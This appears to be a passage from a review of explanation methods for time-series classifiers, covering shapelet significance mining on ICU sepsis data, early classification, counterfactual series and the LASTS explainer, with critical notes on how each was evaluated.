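In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) also studied how to choose examples, but for models that forecast a series instead of classifying it. Their program looks for stretches with notable features, such as a steep trend, a sudden change or a value outside the normal range. It then picks ones that differ from one another.

In one study, 103 participants each saw six example stretches of share prices with a model's forecasts, then tried four times to pick out the same model's forecasts from three candidates. Participants whose examples were chosen by INSIGHTS were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those whose examples were chosen by an existing method, ProtoDash. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the INSIGHTS group rated its explanations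 as significantly more complete and the task as less demanding.

The researchers also interviewed three intensive-care clinicians about a model that forecasts heart rate. The clinicians called the model good and trustworthy whichever set of examples they saw, even a randomly chosen set that gave them almost no insight into it. With the INSIGHTS examples they noticed more, such as how the model handles oscillations, and one correctly spotted that it gives extra weight to the last three readings. But they found it hard to understand particular predictions from examples alone and asked for more information, such as a heat map of the inputs that mattered.

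Highlighting parts of a series helps only if the highlights mean something to the reader. Theissler and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hsu, Liu and Tseng in which the highlighted parts of medical recordings did not fit the doctors' understanding. The highlights came from an attention mechanism, which weights parts of the input differently.

Shapelets may have an advantage here, because they mark unbroken stretches instead of scattered points. In ECG5000, a collection of heartbeats, Lee and colleagues found that INSHAPE's patterns line up with the QRS complex, the sharp spike that appears when the heart's main pumping chambers are activated. Doctors already use the QRS complex to read heartbeats, so they would at least know what the program had marked. But the evidence is a plot of the patterns over the recordings, which doesn't show that doctors would predict the classifier's labels better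 or catch more of its mistakes. A familiar-looking pattern could also raise doctors' confidence more than their accuracy, as the ECG200 rules did.

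## When a pattern is enough, and when users need the case

Whether a short pattern is enough depends on what the user wants to know. Users of a time-series classifier may have at least six questions, and these need different displays.

| Question | What answers it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What separates these classes? | A pattern | The answer concerns the whole training set, which one case can't represent |
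| Does this recording contain the known waveform? | A pattern | The program can mark the match on the recording |
| Has this happened before, and what followed? | A case | A pattern has no outcome of its own |
| Is the training label right? | A case | Someone has to look at the series with that label |
| Does the setting change what this shape means? | A case with its record | A pattern leaves out everything around it |
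| Why not the other class? | A counterfactual | The user needs to see a change that alters the label |

Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction for medicine. Patterns that hold for a whole class can help clinicians find biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease), while patterns in one patient's recording help explain that patient's diagnosis.

Even for the first two questions, a pattern is enough only if the difference between the classes is local, experts have a name for the pattern, and the label depends on only a few patterns. In the experiment with written rules, seeing a pattern helped people a lot when the classes differed in one place, but hardly at all when they differed in several. An unnamed pattern may predict the label as well as a familiar one, such as the QRS complex, but someone still has to work out what it means.

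### What separates these classes?

Medical researchers ask this when they search for biomarkers. *Association mapping in biomedical time series via statistically significant shapelet mining* (Bock, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2018) looks for patterns in the vital signs of intensive-care patients that are more common in those with sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death. Ordinary shapelet searches only rank patterns by how well they separate the training series. The paper's method, S3M, also tests whether a pattern that good could have turned up by chance.

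For each candidate and each possible threshold, S3M counts four groups of hospital stays. Of the sepsis stays, a match the pattern and b don't. Of the control stays, d match and c don't. With n stays in total, the program computes

χ² = n(ac − bd)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + d)(b + c)].

It then converts χ² into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if matches had nothing to do with sepsis.

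A search through 100 series of 100 points needs about a million tests. Even if no pattern had any link to the classes, about 10,000 of these tests would give a p-value below 0.01 by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but this makes the threshold so strict that genuine patterns may fail too.

S3M uses a less strict method, published by Tarone in 1990, that counts only the tests that could pass. In the four-series example, a pattern that occurs in only one series has a χ² of 1.33 and a p-value of 0.25, whichever series that is. It can't be a false positive at any threshold below 0.25, so the program doesn't have to correct for it. The spike, (0,3,0), separates the classes perfectly, with a χ² of 4 and a p-value of 0.046. It passes at a threshold of 0.05, but correcting for just two tests would lower the threshold to 0.025, and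 the spike would fail. Four series are too few to show that any pattern found by searching isn't due to chance.

Bock and colleagues used 355 stays with sepsis and 355 without from the public MIMIC-III database. They took up to 75 hours of each stay, with one value every half hour, and searched for patterns two to three hours long. For blood pressure, they searched only 150 stays. The table compares the single most significant pattern with a forest of decision trees built on random shapelets.

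| Vital sign | Significant patterns | Accuracy, best pattern alone | Accuracy, shapelet forest | Shapelets in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 200 | 70% | 74% | 3,030 |
| Breathing rate | 514 | 71% | 76% | 3,406 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 58 | 75% | 74% | 971 |

One pattern did nearly as well as hundreds or thousands, so showing only that pattern would leave out little. S3M found nothing significant when the labels were shuffled, which is good evidence that the test works.

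They also report that none of the forest's shapelets was significant, but this comparison is uneven. The forest's shapelets were tested for significance on the smaller test set, and for heart rate the threshold was about 200,000 times stricter than S3M's. S3M's best heart-rate pattern would probably have failed the same test. With 70 per cent accuracy on about 236 stays, its p-value would be around 10⁻⁹, well above the threshold of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

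The best pattern for heart rate is a short unstable episode, for blood pressure a spike, and for breathing a sudden drop to a low rate. The drop in breathing rate is surprising because sepsis usually makes patients breathe faster. Bock and colleagues say these findings only suggest hypotheses.

The method also returns too many patterns. In *Enhancing statistical power in temporal biomarker discovery through representative shapelet mining*, Gumbsch, Bock and colleagues (2020) ran S3M on the full sepsis dataset and got 11,895 significant heart-rate patterns, many of them near copies. They warn that a hospital system built on thousands of patterns could overwhelm clinicians with alarms. Their own method, S5M, looks for a small set of distinct patterns such that each discarded pattern resembles one in the set. It chooses the set during significance testing, so near copies don't tighten the significance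 threshold by counting as extra tests. S5M kept 45 patterns for heart rate, 24 for breathing and 56 for blood pressure.

Gumbsch and colleagues then applied S5M to the SOFA score, which rates how badly a patient's organs are failing. They studied patients whose score reached at least 10 within four hours of admission, of whom 1,954 survived intensive care and 546 died. (The paper gives the total as 2,600, but these figures add up to 2,500.) A fall of six points within three hours was associated with survival. A steady score of 13 or a sharp rise from 0 to a plateau at 10 was associated with death. Clinicians already use the score, so they can interpret these patterns without seeing a past case.

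### Does this recording contain the known pattern yet?

A program can also check for a shapelet while a recording is still coming in and classify the patient as soon as it appears. Ghalwash and Obradovic (2012), in *Early classification of multivariate temporal observations by extraction of interpretable shapelets*, did this with gene activity in repeated blood samples. Each of their shapelets covers several genes over the same stretch of time and has a threshold for each gene and a single class. They adjusted information gain so that when two patterns are equally accurate, the one that appears earlier ranks higher.

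For a new patient, the program first reads as many samples as the shortest shapelet needs. It tries the shapelets from best to worst and stops at the first match, assigning that shapelet's class to the patient. If none matches, it reads one more sample and tries again. If there is still no match by the end, the patient remains unclassified.

One dataset came from a study that exposed 17 volunteers to influenza, nine of whom developed symptoms. Using two genes, the program correctly classified a volunteer without symptoms at the fifth of 15 samples, and one with symptoms at the eighth of 16. A marked stretch suits this task well because the user wants to know what has appeared so far. If the user were shown a whole past recording instead, much of it could not yet be compared with the new, incomplete one.

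The median accuracy on the influenza data was 78 per cent after 62.5 per cent of the samples. On data from 20 volunteers exposed to a cold virus, it was 70 per cent after 40 per cent of the samples, while a nearest-neighbour classifier with time warping reached 55 per cent using half of each series. The program also predicted how 52 multiple sclerosis patients would respond to a drug. It used less than half of the samples and was 67 to 71 per cent accurate, depending on the genes used. With one of these gene sets, an earlier model that used every sample had reached 85 per cent, so the early predictions were noticeably less accurate.

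These groups are so small that one volunteer can change the result by several points. Earlier studies also chose the genes using the same patients, so accuracy on new patients would probably be lower. A five-sample pattern in two genes has no familiar name, so a doctor could check that it matched but might not be able to judge whether it makes sense.

### Has this happened before, and what followed?

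A pattern that separates two groups well can still be a poor guide to what will happen to one patient. The best heart-rate pattern of Bock and colleagues matched 163 of 237 sepsis stays in the training data and 69 of 237 control stays, so 70 per cent of the matching stays involved sepsis. But the researchers had balanced the two groups by keeping only 355 of 21,079 control stays. If the pattern matched at the same rates across all the stays, it would match about 244 with sepsis and 6,140 without, and fewer than 4 per cent of the matches would involve sepsis.

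A doctor who saw only the coloured stretch and the word "sepsis" could easily overestimate the risk. A display could correct this by giving the rate of sepsis among all patients. The doctor still wouldn't learn what happened after the episode in earlier patients, such as whether it passed without treatment or how soon their blood pressure fell. To show this, the program would have to retrieve past stays, preferably several, with their outcomes.

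### Is the label right, and does the setting matter?

The sepsis labels came from a rule, not from a doctor's judgement of each stay. A stay counted as sepsis if doctors suspected an infection and the SOFA score rose by at least two points around the same time. Bock and colleagues point out that the controls may include patients who met only one condition, or who had sepsis before the stay or immediately after it. A control stay that matches the pattern may therefore be a false positive or have a doubtful label. The pattern alone isn't enough to tell which, as with the mislabelled spike in the four-series example, so someone has to check that patient's record.

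The record also shows what was happening when the shape appeared. Bock and colleagues filled gaps in the measurements by repeating the previous or next reading, so a flat stretch may mean a stable patient or a missing measurement. They also don't say in their description of the data that they cut the recordings off when sepsis began, so an unstable episode may be an early warning in one patient and a reaction to treatment in another. Similarly, the jump in the SOFA score from 0 to 10 could reflect a sudden decline or the arrival of the first laboratory results.

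Sometimes the only missing context is the time scale. Doctors associate severe sepsis with low heart-rate variability, which seems to contradict a pattern of unstable heart rate. Bock and colleagues explain that heart-rate variability refers to the intervals between single beats, while their pattern shows changes over hours. A labelled time axis would prevent this confusion. The researchers also plotted their best patterns within the original series, which shows the hours before and after each pattern but not the treatment.

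### Why not the other class?

The Native Guide method shows how a series could change to get a different label by copying in part of a real series from the other class. With a shapelet classifier, a program can instead change the series to reverse the results of the tests that led to its label. *Explainable time series tweaking via irreversible and reversible temporal transformations* (2018) introduced this idea for forests of shapelet trees. In *Locally and globally explainable time series tweaking*, Karlsson, Rebane and colleagues (2019) extended it to nearest-neighbour classifiers with any number of neighbours.

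The program takes every path through a tree that ends in the wanted class and alters the series until it passes the path's tests:

- If a test requires a match and there is none, the program takes the closest window and moves its values towards the shapelet until the distance is just below the threshold.
- If a test forbids a match, the program moves each matching window away from the shapelet until the distance is just above the threshold.

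For a shapelet S, a window W and a threshold θ, the altered window is

S + (W − S) · (θ ± ε) / d(W, S),

where ε is a small margin, subtracted to create a match and added to remove one. The program runs the whole forest on the altered series. Among those that the forest puts in the wanted class, it keeps the one closest to the original. Finding the smallest possible change is computationally intractable in general, so this is an approximation. In one version, the program also locks the stretches it has changed, so that later steps can't undo them.

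Suppose a series belongs to class A if its distance to (0,3,0) is below 1.5. To move the flat series B1 into class A with a margin of 0.1, the program changes one window from (0,0,0) to (0,1.6,0). This changes the label, but the new spike is only about half as high as any real one. Because the program stops just past the boundary, the user sees a borderline example of class A rather than a typical one.

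Removing a match can have a stranger result. A series with a spike of height 3.5 is at distance 0.5 from the shapelet. Moving the window directly away from the shapelet raises the spike to 4.6 and the distance to 1.6, which changes the label to B. This explanation is faithful to the rule, which rejects spikes that are too tall. But class B consists of flat series, and few users would accept that their series wasn't labelled B because its spike was too short.

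Karlsson and colleagues illustrate the method with a heartbeat whose label changes from abnormal to normal after a few local changes to the curve. They suggest that practitioners could use such changes to move a patient from sick to healthy. This goes too far, because a practitioner who knows the target curve still doesn't know which treatment would produce it. Their nearest-neighbour version moves the whole series to the centre of a cluster dominated by the wanted class. With one neighbour, each cluster is a single training series, so the counterfactual is a real case.

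*Shapelet-based Model-agnostic Counterfactual Local Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Time-CF, a method that works with any classifier because it uses shapelets only to choose where to make a change. A neural network trained on the training series outside the query's class generates artificial series. Time-CF looks up where a shapelet of the query's class lay in its source series, cuts the same stretch from an artificial series and pastes it into the query. If several results flip the label, it shows the one with the fewest changed points.

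The source position can be the wrong place to make the change. If the query is labelled A because of the spike at its fourth point and the program uses the shapelet from A2, it replaces the fifth to seventh points and leaves the spike unchanged. In tests on four datasets, Time-CF's counterfactuals were closer to the originals than those of Native Guide, which changed nearly every point. Time-CF was less able to find a counterfactual on Wafer, where one class is much larger than the other. The results on realism are hard to interpret because the paper reports that Time-CF did best on Wafer and worse than the others on "an imbalanced dataset", but also describes Wafer as extremely imbalanced.

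### Showing both: how LASTS works

Since users have different questions, a program could show patterns and examples together. Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, argue for this. They suggest that whole series suit planners who ask what could have happened, while patterns suit engineers looking for faults with a specific shape. They also point out that highlighting can't show the importance of a missing pattern, but a rule can. Their program, LASTS, explains one decision of a black box as follows:

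1. An autoencoder compresses the series into a short code. For a simulated series of 128 points, two numbers were enough.
2. The program samples 10,000 codes around this one, decodes them into series and runs the black box on each. It halves the search distance and repeats until every decoded series gets the original label. From the earlier rounds, it keeps the closest series with a different label.
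3. It generates 500 neighbours around this closest counterfactual. Those with the original label serve as prototypes, and the rest as further counterfactuals.
4. It highlights the points where the decoded original and the closest counterfactual differ most.
5. It finds patterns that separate the two groups of neighbours and fits a decision tree to their presence or absence. The original's path becomes a rule listing the patterns that must and must not be present. A second rule shows the smallest change to these conditions that leads to another label.

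For a normal heartbeat from ECG5000, the counterfactuals were premature contractions, with a much lower, V-shaped right end. The rule for "normal" required two patterns, and the rule for a premature contraction required the first without the second. A user could read the rule, then look at the generated heartbeats to see the two patterns in a complete curve.

By default, the patterns are strings of letters, each standing for a coarse level of the series. LASTS can use learned shapelets instead, but these were less faithful to the black box, a deep neural network. The table shows how often the tree gave the same label as the black box on the series being explained. The last column is for a single shapelet tree trained on the whole dataset.

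| Dataset | LASTS with letter patterns | LASTS with shapelets | Single shapelet tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated shapes) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coffee | 100% | 93% | 75% |
| ECG200 | 100% | 98% | 69% |
| Gun/NoGun | 98% | 84% | 93% |

This test is easy to pass, because LASTS fits a new tree for every series and the test checks the tree only on that series. A tree that always output the black box's label for that series would score 100 per cent. Spinnato and colleagues also report a stricter measure: of the neighbours that a rule covers, the share that the black box gives the label the rule predicts. On 15 datasets, with a different black box, this was 91 to 100 per cent for the main rule and 78 to 99 per cent for the counterfactual rule. But on seven of the datasets, the counterfactual rule covered fewer than a tenth of the neighbours, so it often describes only a few of the ways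 to get another label.

To measure stability, the researchers compared the highlighting for each series with that for its nearest neighbour. LASTS gave more similar results than SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, on 14 of the 15 datasets. The test favours LASTS because the researchers chose neighbours by their codes, and LASTS derives its highlighting from the same codes. They did not test whether the rules or examples are stable. When they deleted or restored the highlighted points, the two methods did about equally well.

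The LASTS evaluation tested the examples on a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of people. The classifier classified the original series more accurately with a few LASTS examples than with the same number of real series. But LASTS had generated its examples near the original, while the real series were a random sample, so the nearest real series would have been a fairer comparison.

### What showing both costs

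The first drawback is reading time. The display for the ECG5000 heartbeat has six parts: the original, the prototypes, the counterfactuals, the highlighting and two rules. A main rule has between one and five patterns on average, depending on the dataset. The parts may also mark different places. For this heartbeat, the highlighting covered only the last points, while the rules pointed to another difference. Spinnato and colleagues expect such mismatches, because a small change in shape can matter to a rule but barely show in the highlighting. The user still has to reconcile them, and nobody has measured how long this takes or whether it improves decisions. Clinicians in an earlier study said they wouldn't spend time on raw curves when a decision was urgent. So it seems best to show the pattern first and the case when the user asks for it.

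Privacy is a reason to hide the case until then, because the outcome and treatment that make a real example useful also make the patient easier to identify. LASTS generates its examples, which seems to avoid this problem, but its autoencoder learns from the training series, and one of the heartbeat datasets has only 23 of them. A generated heartbeat could be very close to a real patient's, and Spinnato and colleagues did not check for this.

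Generated examples can also mislead, because their labels come from the black box. If the black box wrongly classifies an abnormal heartbeat as normal, LASTS may show several similar heartbeats with the same wrong label. A doctor who mistook these for recordings from past patients might take the repeated error as confirmation. The curves can also look cleaner than real recordings, because the autoencoder removes noise. A display should therefore mark generated series clearly, with a note that the black box assigned their labels. Users with questions about past outcomes or doubtful labels need to see a real series.
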